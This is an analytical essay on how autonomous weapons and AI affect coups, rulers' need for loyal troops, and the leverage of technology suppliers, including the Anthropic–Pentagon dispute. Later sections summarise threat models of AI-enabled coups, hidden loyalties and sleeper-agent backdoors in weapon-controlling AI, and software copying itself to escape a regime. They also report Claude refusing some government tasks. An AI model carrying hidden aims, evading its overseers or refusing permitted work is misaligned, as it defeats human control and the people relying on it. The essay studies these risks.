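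Crewed aircraft had already made it possible to wage a campaign with almost no casualties on the attacking side. NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999 without losing anyone in combat. In September 2014 a large majority of Americans favoured air strikes against the Islamic State, but far fewer favoured ground troops, according to a CBS News and New York Times poll that Walsh and Schulzke cite. Obama sent aircraft and ruled out ground combat. He may have been following public opinion, but he also thought another ground war would be a mistake, and we can't tell from his decision alone which reason mattered more.

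Reluctance to go to war can also do harm. After American soldiers were killed in Somalia, the United States was very reluctant to intervene anywhere in Africa, and in 1994 it did nothing to stop the genocide in Rwanda. The journalist Zack Beauchamp and the philosopher Julian Savulescu argue that drones could make governments more willing to rescue people in such cases. But stopping killers armed with machetes in thousands of villages would probably have required people on the ground.

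Autonomy may make more difference to ground wars than to air strikes. A Reaper pilot in Nevada is already safe from the enemy, so making the aircraft autonomous would not protect him further, as Walsh and Schulzke point out. Robots that could replace infantry would save many more soldiers and might remove a much larger obstacle to war. In 2020 Azerbaijan used Turkish and Israeli drones very effectively to retake territory from Armenian forces, but it still lost about 2,900 soldiers. No government has yet been able to conquer and hold territory without risking its infantry, so nobody has observed how often governments would try if they could.

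## Could rulers with automated forces do without loyal troops?

Rulers also use soldiers against their own citizens. A ruler who wants troops to clear a square or arrest members of parliament worries less about casualties than about whether the troops will obey. Automated forces could help even if they make nobody more willing to take part, because the ruler may need fewer people to cooperate.

### How few willing people are enough?

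Suppose a task needs *K* people, and a ruler can assign *M* people to it, of whom a share *w* will obey. The order can succeed only if *wM* is at least *K*. In a hypothetical army of 10,000 soldiers of whom 3 per cent are willing, 300 will obey, which is too few for a task that needs 2,000 people but enough for one that needs 200.

A ruler who wanted to arrest 1,000 opponents in one night would need 500 teams of four, or 2,000 people, if each team could make two arrests before morning. Machines would have to do nine-tenths of the work to cut that to 200 people.

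If a task needs *K* people and the army has *M*, the ruler needs a share *K*/*M* of the army to be willing. In an army of 10,000, that share falls from 20 to 2 per cent if automation cuts the number needed from 2,000 to 200. But if machines also reduce the army to 500 people, the share rises to 40 per cent. Automation therefore makes obedience easier to obtain only if *K* falls by a larger proportion than *M*. A ruler can make up for a small army by choosing its members carefully. If 60 per cent of the 500 are willing, they provide 300 people, more than the 200 needed.

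The ruler also has to identify the willing soldiers, and the others have good reason to hide their reluctance. Suppose 300 of the 10,000 soldiers are willing, and that 90 per cent of them pass a loyalty test, along with 10 per cent of the rest. Then 270 willing and 970 unwilling soldiers pass, and a unit of 200 drawn at random from them would include only about 44 willing soldiers. Two more equally accurate tests would leave about 219 willing and ten unwilling soldiers, but only if the errors were independent, and someone who can fake loyalty once can probably do it three times. Rulers therefore look for evidence that is harder to fake, such as family ties or participation in an earlier crackdown.

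Finally, the ruler needs the 9,700 unwilling soldiers not to intervene. If just 5 per cent of them fought for the other side, the ruler's 200 would face 485 opponents with military training. A ruler who trusts so few soldiers has to keep the others away from the capital, or at least from their ammunition.

### Why an army protects its ruler

Many rulers have more to fear from their generals than from ordinary soldiers who are reluctant to follow orders. An army strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove him, a problem known as the guardianship dilemma. Coups caused more than two-thirds of unconstitutional changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002, according to figures from political scientist Milan Svolik.

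*The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) reduces the problem to a game between a ruler and a general. The ruler chooses a general and decides how many resources to give him. The general then stays loyal or attempts a coup. Whoever is in charge afterwards faces an outside threat, such as a foreign army or a rebellion.

Let *s* be the general's strength, which combines his resources and his competence, and let the ruler's own guards have a strength of 1. A coup succeeds with probability *s*/(*s* + 1). If the outside threat has strength *T*, the general defeats it with probability *s*/(*s* + *T*). Ruling the country is worth 1 to him, and death or prison is worth 0. His privileges under the present ruler are worth *b*, and attempting a coup costs him *c*. He keeps his privileges only if he defeats the threat, so his two options are worth

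loyalty: *b* × *s*/(*s* + *T*)

coup: *s*/(*s* + 1) × *s*/(*s* + *T*) − *c*

McMahon and Slantchev use *b* = 0.25 and *c* = 0.3 in their charts. With those values, a coup by a general of strength 4 has an 80 per cent chance of success, and the general's choice depends on the threat.

| Outside threat | Chance of defeating it | Value of loyalty | Value of a coup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (*T* = 1) | 80% | 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20 | 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.34 |
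| Strong (*T* = 4) | 50% | 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 | 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.10 |

The general attempts a coup when the threat is weak and stays loyal when it is strong. The threat would remain after a coup, so a stronger one makes him less likely to keep the power he seizes, without reducing what he gives up to attempt the coup. With these numbers, he is loyal whenever *T* is at least 3.3.

A ruler who knows that the threat is weak can still prevent a coup by giving the general a weaker force. When *T* = 1, cutting his strength from 4 to about 2.2 is enough to keep him loyal, but it lowers the chance of defeating the threat from 80 to 69 per cent. In the model, a ruler who knows the size of the threat always accepts a lower chance of defeating it if that is necessary to keep the general loyal, so no coup ever happens.

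Coups happen in the model because the general knows more about the threat than the ruler does. If she fears a strong enemy and gives him a strength of 4, but he finds that the enemy is weak, he will turn on her. If she wrongly assumes the enemy is weak and limits him to 2.2, he will be loyal but have only a 35 per cent chance of winning.

The evidence for this is suggestive. Other researchers have found fewer coups when countries are at war, as the model predicts, but McMahon and Slantchev acknowledge that officers at the front may just have fewer opportunities to plot. A serious threat also doesn't always make soldiers loyal. In Mali, soldiers overthrew President Amadou Toumani Touré in March 2012 during a Tuareg rebellion, and within weeks the rebels had taken the whole north of the country.

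The model also leaves the general only two choices. Paine (2022), in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, adds that an army can decline to defend the ruler against an uprising or a rebellion. Dictators, he argues, fear competent armies mainly because such armies often survive a change of regime intact and so have little reason to save the old one. In the example, suppose the strong threat is a popular uprising, and the general expects to keep privileges worth 0.2 under the new government if he stands aside. Loyalty is worth 0.125 and a coup 0.10, so he lets the ruler fall. (Paine's own model is more elaborate.)

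On this account, a competent army is loyal only when a radical movement endangers everyone in the regime, because the army's officers then can't expect to survive under the next government. Egypt's generals, who kept their power after Mubarak fell, fit the argument well. But generals can misjudge how the next government will treat them, as Iran's military leaders did when they declared themselves neutral in February 1979. The revolutionary government executed many of them.

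### Giving the general machines

Neither model includes autonomous weapons. The inferences in this part follow from changing their assumptions, and no data yet exist to test them.

If machines replace most of the soldiers but a general still commands the force, he no longer has to persuade colonels to join him, hide the plot from thousands of people, or wonder whether his infantry will march on the palace. This should make a coup easier and so lower *c*. If *c* falls from 0.3 to 0.1, a coup when the threat is strong is worth 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.30 to him, far more than the 0.125 he gets from loyalty, so the threat no longer keeps him loyal. To be safe from a coup, the ruler would have to cut the general's strength from 4 to about 1.55, which would lower the chance of defeating the enemy from 50 to 28 per cent.

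McMahon and Slantchev also suggest that very large and complex armies may be harder to plot in, which might help explain why the armies of the Soviet Union, China and North Korea stayed out of power. They think this protection is rare because few countries have the population for such an army. If they are right that size can protect a ruler, a ruler whose force had the firepower of a huge army but the staff of a small one would lose that protection.

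A general's power over the government also depends on the type of machine he commands. McMahon and Slantchev observe that submarines and fighter jets may be very useful in a war but of little use in a coup. Similarly, a munition built to attack enemy radars couldn't be used to arrest a cabinet. Armed ground robots near the capital would give him much more power.

The conclusions change if the ruler commands the machines herself. In the model, a ruler who hires no general can't suffer a coup, but she has to fight with only her own competence, and the general in the paper's charts is sixteen times as competent as she is. If software could run a war as well as a good general and would not try to seize power, she could build as strong an army as she liked without risking a coup. Current autonomous weapons are far from capable of this, since they select and attack targets within a plan that officers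 have made.

Automation changes Paine's argument less while people still operate the machines, because operators, unlike robots, expect to have careers under the next government. If few people can operate the weapons, those who can may reasonably expect any new government to need them, which gives them more reason to stand aside than a replaceable infantryman has.

### Whose support would a ruler still need?

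Political scientists also study how many supporters a ruler can lose and still stay in power. In selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues developed, the selectorate is everyone with some say in who rules. The winning coalition is the part of it whose support the leader must keep. This coalition may be millions of voters in an election, or a few dozen officers and officials in a military dictatorship.

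Suppose a dictator needs 100 supporters out of a selectorate of 10,000 and pays each 10 a year. A challenger could also pay 10, but once in power he can choose his 100 long-term supporters from all 10,000. A supporter who defects to him therefore has only a 1 per cent chance of a lasting place, and gives up a secure 10 a year for an expected 0.1. In this theory, small coalitions are loyal because their members are easy to replace. If the leader needed 5,000 supporters, a defector would have a 50 per cent chance of a place, and the leader would have to treat supporters much better.

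Heather Roff, who studies the ethics of military technology, applied the theory to autonomous weapons in an essay for the blog Duck of Minerva. A leader has to reward the people who keep him in power, including those who carry out his violence. But if weapons linked to facial recognition and online surveillance could find and attack opponents by themselves, he would not have to pay people to do this or worry about their discontent. He could even intimidate his own coalition instead of rewarding it. Roff concludes that dictators would have strong reasons to buy such weapons for use at home, even if they had no foreign enemy.

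She considers two objections. The first is that leaders need large bureaucracies, whose members want something in return for their support. She accepts this but replies that every past system of terror has depended on corruptible and fickle people, so history may be a poor guide to one that doesn't rely on them. The second is that constant surveillance and terror eventually provoke a revolt. She answers that whether this happens depends on the regime's technology and its access to foreign aid or other easy money.

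Roff is persuasive about the leader's incentives but less so about the bureaucracy. Her reply shows that a regime could stop depending on the people who carry out its violence, but not that it could do without those who collect its taxes, run its power stations or maintain its weapons. Her argument also depends on weapons that can patrol a country and identify opponents with little human help, which no government has.

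A reader's comment under Roff's essay describes a version that needs much less capable machines, in which police use remotely controlled riot-control robots. There could be fewer operators than ordinary riot police, and digital records would let superiors check what each one did. The government could also put many unarmed operators in a few buildings, where a small number of armed loyalists could watch them.

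Some of the equipment already exists. In 2018 Israeli forces dropped tear gas from drones on Palestinian protesters near the Gaza fence. The 300 willing people in the opening example could run 300 machines if each machine needed its own operator, or 1,500 if each operator could handle five. Soldiers who limit a crackdown often do so by going slowly, as in Moscow and Seoul. Close supervision of the operators would make slow or half-hearted obedience much harder to hide, which may matter as much as needing fewer people.

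Selectorate theory does not clearly predict whether the remaining insiders would gain or lose bargaining power. Suppose machines let the dictator reduce the coalition from 100 to ten. If a challenger could still choose his ten from 10,000 people, a defector's chance of a lasting place would fall to 0.1 per cent, and the insiders would depend more on the dictator than before. But if the challenger had to choose from the only 20 people in the country who knew how to run the machines, the chance would be 50 per cent, and the insiders could demand a great deal. A smaller coalition would therefore not necessarily be cheaper or safer for the dictator.

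Replacing people may also frighten those who are left. *The Logic of Political Survival Revisited* (2024) extends the theory by varying how sure insiders are of keeping their places. In one version they are unsure only of what would happen to them after a coup, and in another they are just as unsure of keeping their places without one. An insider whose place is insecure has less to lose by plotting. A dictator who begins to replace insiders with software might therefore face the most danger partway through, while the remaining insiders still have enough power to stop the process.

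### If machines could do everything

Two reports from 2025 consider much more capable AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that states serve their citizens partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. It compares a state that no longer needs people to one that lives on oil revenue, which can ignore its citizens more easily because it hardly taxes them.

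Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways in which security forces restrain a government. If a government treats its soldiers or the people they come from too badly, the army may stage a coup or stand by while others overthrow the government. Soldiers and police can also refuse particular orders. Automation weakens both restraints. Kulveit and colleagues also expect surveillance to weaken protest, because a state that could predict unrest might stop it before it became dangerous.

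Recruiting foreigners, as Bahrain's monarchy did, only partly loosens these restraints, because foreign recruits still expect pay and may go home if the regime looks doomed. Kulveit and colleagues write that AI systems don't build up their own power bases or challenge authority out of conviction, if people succeed in controlling them. That is a large condition, and if people fail to meet it, the ruler may lose power along with everyone else.

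Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar are more concerned with how a small group might seize power in the first place. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written for a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, they identify three dangers:

- A head of state or other leader could replace people with AI systems loyal to him alone.
- Someone could build hidden loyalties into AI systems that later control weapons.
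- A few officials or company executives could keep the best AI for themselves and use it to plan a coup, design weapons or break into military computers.

In one of their scenarios, which involves no conspiracy, a government that fears a rival hurries to replace soldiers with robots. The robots are trained to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody has settled which comes first, so in some situations they would carry out an illegal order that a soldier might have refused. This is quite a plausible procurement mistake, though it requires robots that can replace soldiers.

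Forethought states that all three dangers depend on AI far more capable than what existed in April 2025. It assumes systems that outperform the best human experts in fields such as strategy, weapons design and hacking, and robots that can fully replace soldiers. AI has improved a lot since then, particularly in software, but nobody has built robots that can do this.

Forethought also warns that a ruler could later replace even the allies who helped him take power. Allies can foresee this. A general who expects software to replace him within a year has a strong reason to refuse to help, unless he thinks he can take control of the machines himself or expects the other allies to help anyway.

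### Is an obedient machine loyal?

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) disputes that autonomous AI would make authoritarian rulers secure. It argues that an AI agent can only simulate loyalty to a nation or a party. Governments also can't jail an AI agent or deter it with the threat of jail, and software can copy itself or move elsewhere. Autonomous agents might therefore break the law or undermine the regime.

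A ruler with automated forces needs machines that reliably follow his orders. They don't have to feel loyalty, just as the rifles that have kept many dictators in power didn't. He can also check the machines' reliability in some ways that don't work with people. Engineers can run the same software through thousands of simulated crises, whereas a colonel who knows he is being tested will give the answers expected of him.

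The argument is much stronger against AI that can recognise tests. Forethought points to demonstrations in which researchers trained "sleeper agents", AI systems that behave well until a particular condition appears and then follow a hidden aim. If a ruler's engineers couldn't detect such an aim, a perfect test record would be weak evidence that the machines were loyal. All those running the same software might then turn on him at once, whereas disloyal soldiers would first have to find one another.

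### Who builds and repairs the machines?

A ruler who automates the army exchanges soldiers for technicians and suppliers, whose leverage depends on how easily he can replace them.

Technicians are often in a poor position to refuse to take part in a particular crime. Unlike an operator, who can see the crowd, a mechanic who fixes a robot on Monday may not know where it will go on Friday. Rulers may also need few mechanics. If two mechanics can service 40 robots a day, 50 can service 1,000, and those robots might replace thousands of soldiers.

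The need for maintenance would do little to stop a sudden coup, but it would make it hard to govern a country for years with hardly any human support. Robots with full batteries and ammunition could storm a parliament overnight even if every mechanic went on strike. Without mechanics, they couldn't occupy a city for months, since most of Ukraine's ground robots need attention after about a day. This obstacle would disappear only if machines could also make and repair one another, which would require the much more capable AI that Forethought describes.

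### Would rival forces keep each other in check?

A country could divide its machines among several agencies. Suppose the general of strength 4 shares his machines equally with a rival who would defend the ruler, leaving each with a strength of 2. If the general attempts a coup, he faces a combined strength of 3, made up of the rival's 2 and the ruler's own guards' 1, so his chance of success is 40 per cent instead of 80. Even if winning gave him all the machines, a coup against a weak outside threat would be worth only 0.4 × 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.02, compared with 0.20 for loyalty.

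Rival forces may no longer deter a coup if automation makes plotting easier. With *c* at 0.1, the same coup is worth 0.22, slightly more than loyalty. Rival forces also protect whoever controls all of them, so they are a check on ambitious generals more than on an ambitious ruler. To restrain the ruler, some forces would have to answer to someone else, such as a parliament or regional governments.

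Dictators have long used rival armed forces. The political scientist Erica De Bruin found that coups were less likely to succeed where governments had armed units outside the regular military, but that creating such a unit could provoke a coup, because officers saw it as a threat. Separate machine forces may cause the same resentment. If two agencies used the same software supplier, both might also be open to the same intruder or to the same hidden loyalty built into the software. For this reason, Forethought wants governments to buy military AI from several independent companies.

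### What today's machines can do for a ruler

Current software can automate surveillance more than any other part of repression. East Germany's Stasi had about 91,000 full-time employees in 1989, and roughly twice as many informers, to watch some 16 million people. With software, a much smaller staff can now search messages and match faces in crowds. This helps a ruler find opponents, and perhaps also disloyal officers who fake their way through loyalty tests.

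A government that has found 1,000 opponents still needs people to break down doors, search flats, make arrests and run prisons, and ground robots can't yet clear a building as infantry can. It could instead send armed drones against a crowd, since killing from the air is much easier to automate than making arrests. That might be enough to terrify people for a while, but a ruler who wants to keep the city working has to do more than disperse crowds.

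The modest claims therefore hold for present weapons, which can reduce the number of willing people a ruler needs for some kinds of surveillance and crowd control. No existing force could carry out Roff's automated system of terror or achieve the full replacement of soldiers that Kulveit and colleagues and Forethought discuss. But a ruler doesn't need full automation to benefit. In the opening example, needing 200 people instead of 2,000 was enough, though the ruler still depended on those 200.

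### Could machines protect a government from its officers?

Automation might also make coups harder, because officers who plot need people to lead. After the attempted coup in Turkey in July 2016, many of the conscripts who had been on the streets said their commanders had told them it was an exercise. If machines that moved only with the government's authorisation had replaced those conscripts, the plotters would have had far fewer people to deceive and could not have sent the machines onto the bridges.

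If the officers hold the authorisation codes instead, they could act against the ruler without deceiving or persuading anyone below them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) recognises that automated forces could secure a dictator's power but could also make coups more likely. Forethought adds that plotters may need only a fraction of the machines, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could stop other units from intervening.

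Automated forces could therefore make an elected government safer from its generals but leave citizens less safe from the government. If only the president can activate the machines, a colonel can't use them to seize the television station, but he also can't hold them back when the president orders them to close parliament. Requiring several officials to authorise their use would make both the coup and the closure of parliament harder, at least while those officials are willing to disagree with one another.

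## Who can still refuse when few soldiers are needed?

A ruler who needs 200 people instead of 2,000 has fewer people to win over, but each does more of the work. How much power this gives them depends on how quickly the ruler can replace them.

### What one refusal costs

Consider two hypothetical cases. If 20 people run one weapon system, one person's refusal removes about a twentieth of that system's capacity. If one person runs five systems, a refusal stops all five until a replacement arrives. A rough measure of a person's leverage is the number of machines that depend on them multiplied by the days it takes to replace them.

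| Who refuses | Machines per person | Days to replace | Machine-days lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of a crew of 20 | 0.05 | 30 | 1.5 |
| Pilot of one drone (a year's training) | 1 | 365 | 365 |
| Supervisor of five drones (a month's training) | 5 | 30 | 150 |
| Supervisor of five drones, with a trained spare nearby | 5 | 1 | 5 |

The supervisor of five drones is easier to replace than the pilot of one, and so has less leverage, because software that flies the drones also makes the job quicker to learn. Work often doesn't divide evenly, so some people are harder to do without than others. A crew of 20 may manage well with 19, or may be unable to operate if the missing sailor is the only one who can repair the radar.

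A small group can agree to refuse more easily than an army can, but a government can also watch it more closely and afford to pay each member more. A bonus of $1 million each would cost $50 million for 50 specialists and $10 billion for 10,000 soldiers.

Specialists can also overestimate how much their employer needs them. In August 1981 nearly 13,000 American air traffic controllers went on strike, and President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 of them. Supervisors, controllers who had stayed at work and several hundred military controllers kept well over half of flights running. The government took years to rebuild the workforce, but the strikers lost, because a reduced service was good enough in the meantime.

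### Operators and mechanics

Drone operators have more power over a single strike than over a policy. If a target will be in view for only ten minutes, an operator who refuses to fire may prevent the strike even if a replacement arrives within the hour. But the commander can give the next mission to someone else. The US Air Force paid Reaper crews larger bonuses when it was short of them, so scarcity gave them some bargaining power, but there is no sign that they used it to limit strikes.

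Mechanics can do more damage by leaving, though the effects take longer to appear. In early 2021 American contractors did all the maintenance on the Afghan air force's Black Hawk helicopters and C-130 transport aircraft. US military advisers warned that without contractors, none of the air force's aircraft types would stay fit for combat for more than a few months. The contractors left with the American troops, and by the summer the air force was struggling to keep its aircraft flying. The mechanics left because the US government decided to withdraw, not because they refused to work, but the result shows how much damage a refusal could have done.

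A mechanic is easier to replace than his employer, which may own the manuals, spare parts and software. GAO has repeatedly reported that the US military lacks technical data it needs to repair the F-35 fighter without contractors.

If software engineers resign, the programs they have already delivered keep working. Their absence matters once the enemy finds a new way to jam the drones and nobody can update the code.

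### Google's employees and Project Maven

The Pentagon created Project Maven in April 2017 to speed up its use of machine learning, and Google helped build software that recognised objects in drone video. In April 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work. More than 4,000 eventually signed, about one in twenty of the company's staff, and roughly a dozen resigned. Although the employees couldn't shut Maven down, they could take their skills elsewhere, because technology companies were competing fiercely for AI engineers.

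Bloomberg reported that nine Google engineers had refused to build an "air gap", a security feature that would physically separate a government customer's data from everyone else's. Google needed the feature to compete for sensitive military contracts, and managers postponed it.

In June 2018 Google announced that it would not renew the Maven contract when it expired the following year. It also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons, and for surveillance that violated international norms. That October it withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, because the work might conflict with those principles and because it lacked some required certifications.

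Palantir, an American data-analysis company, took over Maven from Google. Its Maven Smart System has become a flagship part of a NATO intelligence and surveillance programme, according to the Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*. The protest changed Google's business for several years, but it doesn't seem to have held back the American military for long.

The employees' power over Google didn't last either. The company cut about 12,000 jobs in 2023, and in 2024 it fired about 50 people after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. In February 2025 it removed the pledges on weapons and surveillance from its principles. Senior executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments to support national security. The Belfer Center notes that Meta and OpenAI have also dropped earlier bans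 on military use. The job cuts suggest that Google found most of its staff easier to replace than in 2018, though leading AI researchers were still scarce.

### Microsoft and an Israeli intelligence unit

In August 2025 the Guardian, working with two Israeli news outlets, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military eavesdropping agency, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft, whose terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians, ordered an outside review. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report and had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

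Microsoft acted as a company, but its employees had campaigned for months against its work for the Israeli military. It fired several of them after protests at its offices but eventually adopted part of their demand.

The restriction probably reduced the unit's surveillance very little. According to the Guardian, the unit moved its recordings out of Microsoft's data centre in the Netherlands within days of the August report and planned to move them to Amazon's cloud. Microsoft disabled the services seven weeks after the report and kept its other contracts with the Israeli military. Recordings are fairly easy to copy to another company's servers, so a cloud supplier with large competitors has little power over a customer who has time to leave.

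### Anthropic's two conditions

In early 2026 the American military was much more dependent on Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research, later called it a mistake that the department had been "solely reliant on one model", as Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms allowed the Pentagon to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and support offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic couldn't directly see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical means of enforcing these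 limits, which existed only in the contract.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where mistakes could be grave. He also thought AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law had never anticipated. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department wanted neither mass surveillance of Americans nor weapons that operate without human involvement, according to the radio station WFMD. If that was true, the two sides disagreed mainly about whether a supplier could rule out a lawful use.

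On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave him three days to agree. Hegseth said other suppliers had never raised such concerns. If Anthropic refused, he would treat it as a danger to national security by designating it a supply chain risk and cutting it off from the military and its contractors. Alternatively, he might treat it as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private companies to meet defence needs, to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

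Amodei replied that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, including non-military business. The Pentagon gave itself six months to replace Claude. The next day the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and the military kept using Claude to support its bombing campaign, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*.

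### Two courts and two laws

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures in March, saying that if the Pentagon had real security concerns, it "could just stop using Claude". On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand.

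By then the government had dropped its central argument, that Anthropic had a back door into Claude after the Pentagon installed it. It also conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Lin agreed that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked.

The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit took a different view of the other law. In April it declined to suspend the designation because it didn't want judges managing the military's supply of AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic might redesign Claude to block work the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary. The judges didn't doubt the company's good intentions, but said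 the law concerned "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. Judge Karen Henderson dissented on whether the law's definition of a supply chain risk covers the company.

Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the court's majority was worried about AI models "shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. Anthropic couldn't have shut down a model the Pentagon had already installed. But it trained Claude and could supply updates, and the court also cited occasions when the model had refused government tasks, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In one of those cases, in 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using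 the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. This is weak evidence of a danger to military operations, though a future update could in principle create one.

### How quickly the Pentagon replaced Claude

Officials and insiders disagree about how hard it was to do without Claude. On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90 per cent of classified work had moved to other models, and that all work on Maven had moved months earlier. He said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, far faster than either. In October Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the change had not affected operations, according to *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026).

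In *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline, former officials and contractors said the military was still using Claude for intelligence and for operations against Iran a week before the Pentagon announced that it had stopped. By then the August deadline had passed. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former defence official, said the delay showed that such systems are "not just plug and play".

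Michael and Sankar both have an interest in making the replacement sound easy, and most of the BBC's sources were anonymous. The missed deadline favours the BBC's account and suggests that Anthropic's leverage lasted about seven months. But Anthropic didn't use that leverage to interrupt military work. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and the company said it had never objected to a particular operation.

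OpenAI, Google and xAI all signed contracts with the Pentagon during the dispute. OpenAI says its contracts also forbid the use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance or "to direct autonomous weapons systems", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Although this sounds almost identical to what Anthropic wanted, the contract wording that OpenAI published around the end of February barred its technology from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law or Pentagon policy already required human control. The Pentagon's directive doesn't clearly require a person to approve each attack, so such a ban may prevent very little.

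On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The court had apparently not decided whether to rehear the case by early December. Until it does, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it, but the designation doesn't bar other federal agencies from using Anthropic's products.

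Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, but the company has survived comfortably. Its stock market listing on 19 November raised $81.3 billion, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, more than 400 times the maximum value of the Pentagon agreement. By 1 December the company was offering its cybersecurity model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to approved American public-sector teams, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). Few companies could reject a defence ministry's terms with so little financial harm, and nor could an individual engineer with a mortgage to pay.

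### The trade-off between competence and control

A government that lacks a skill has to rely on people who have it. The better they are, the harder they are to supervise or replace, so they gain power over the government. But controlling them tightly can prevent them from doing their best work or drive them away. Kenneth Abbott and his colleagues describe this problem in *The Governor's Dilemma* (2020). In *The Competence-Control Tradeoff in Military AI Innovation* (2025), Kruck and Johansen apply it to governments and private experts on autonomous weapons. The guardianship dilemma is a version of the same problem in which the expert is a general.

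The cost of replacing a supplier roughly limits the conditions the supplier can impose. Suppose a government values the best company's software at $100 million a year and the next best at $90 million, and switching would cost $30 million. Over two years, the government would lose $20 million in value by switching, plus the $30 million switching cost, so it should tolerate restrictions that cost it less than $50 million. If it has already installed the second company's software alongside the first, switching costs almost nothing and the limit falls to about $20 million.

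The Pentagon has chosen to buy from several suppliers. Michael said this was because the leading model changes every month, but the policy also makes each supplier easier to replace. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the department to include an "any lawful use" clause in all its contracts for AI services. These measures give the Pentagon more control without requiring it to build its own models, which would probably be worse than the suppliers'.

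A government can also try to recruit the experts into its military. The US Army has appointed executives from Meta, OpenAI and Palantir to a new unit called Detachment 201. China relies more on compulsion, through laws that require companies to cooperate with state security agencies. Compulsion works better for obtaining existing software than for getting good new work from resentful engineers. Punishing one supplier may also deter others from criticising the government, or from working for it at all.

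### Should companies be able to refuse?

Some people think refusal by companies and their employees could partly replace soldiers' reluctance as a check on government. Engineers often know better than ministers how their software fails, and may object before anyone uses it. They can also draw attention to uses that lawmakers haven't considered, as Amodei tried to do with surveillance. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in court, as did retired senior officers and former service secretaries, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The government's retaliation was one of the issues in the case, so Anthropic's supporters didn't necessarily agree that suppliers should limit military operations.

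Critics reply that nobody elected these companies. Unlike a soldier who refuses an order, a chief executive faces no court martial and answers mainly to shareholders. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to the uncertainty for the military when an essential supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses". Amodei conceded that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

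The critics' stronger example is Starlink, the satellite internet service of Musk's company SpaceX. In 2022 Ukraine asked SpaceX to extend coverage to Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, where it wanted to attack the Russian fleet with naval drones. Musk refused, and later said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. Ukraine had no comparable network, so one businessman blocked an operation that an elected government had chosen in its own defence.

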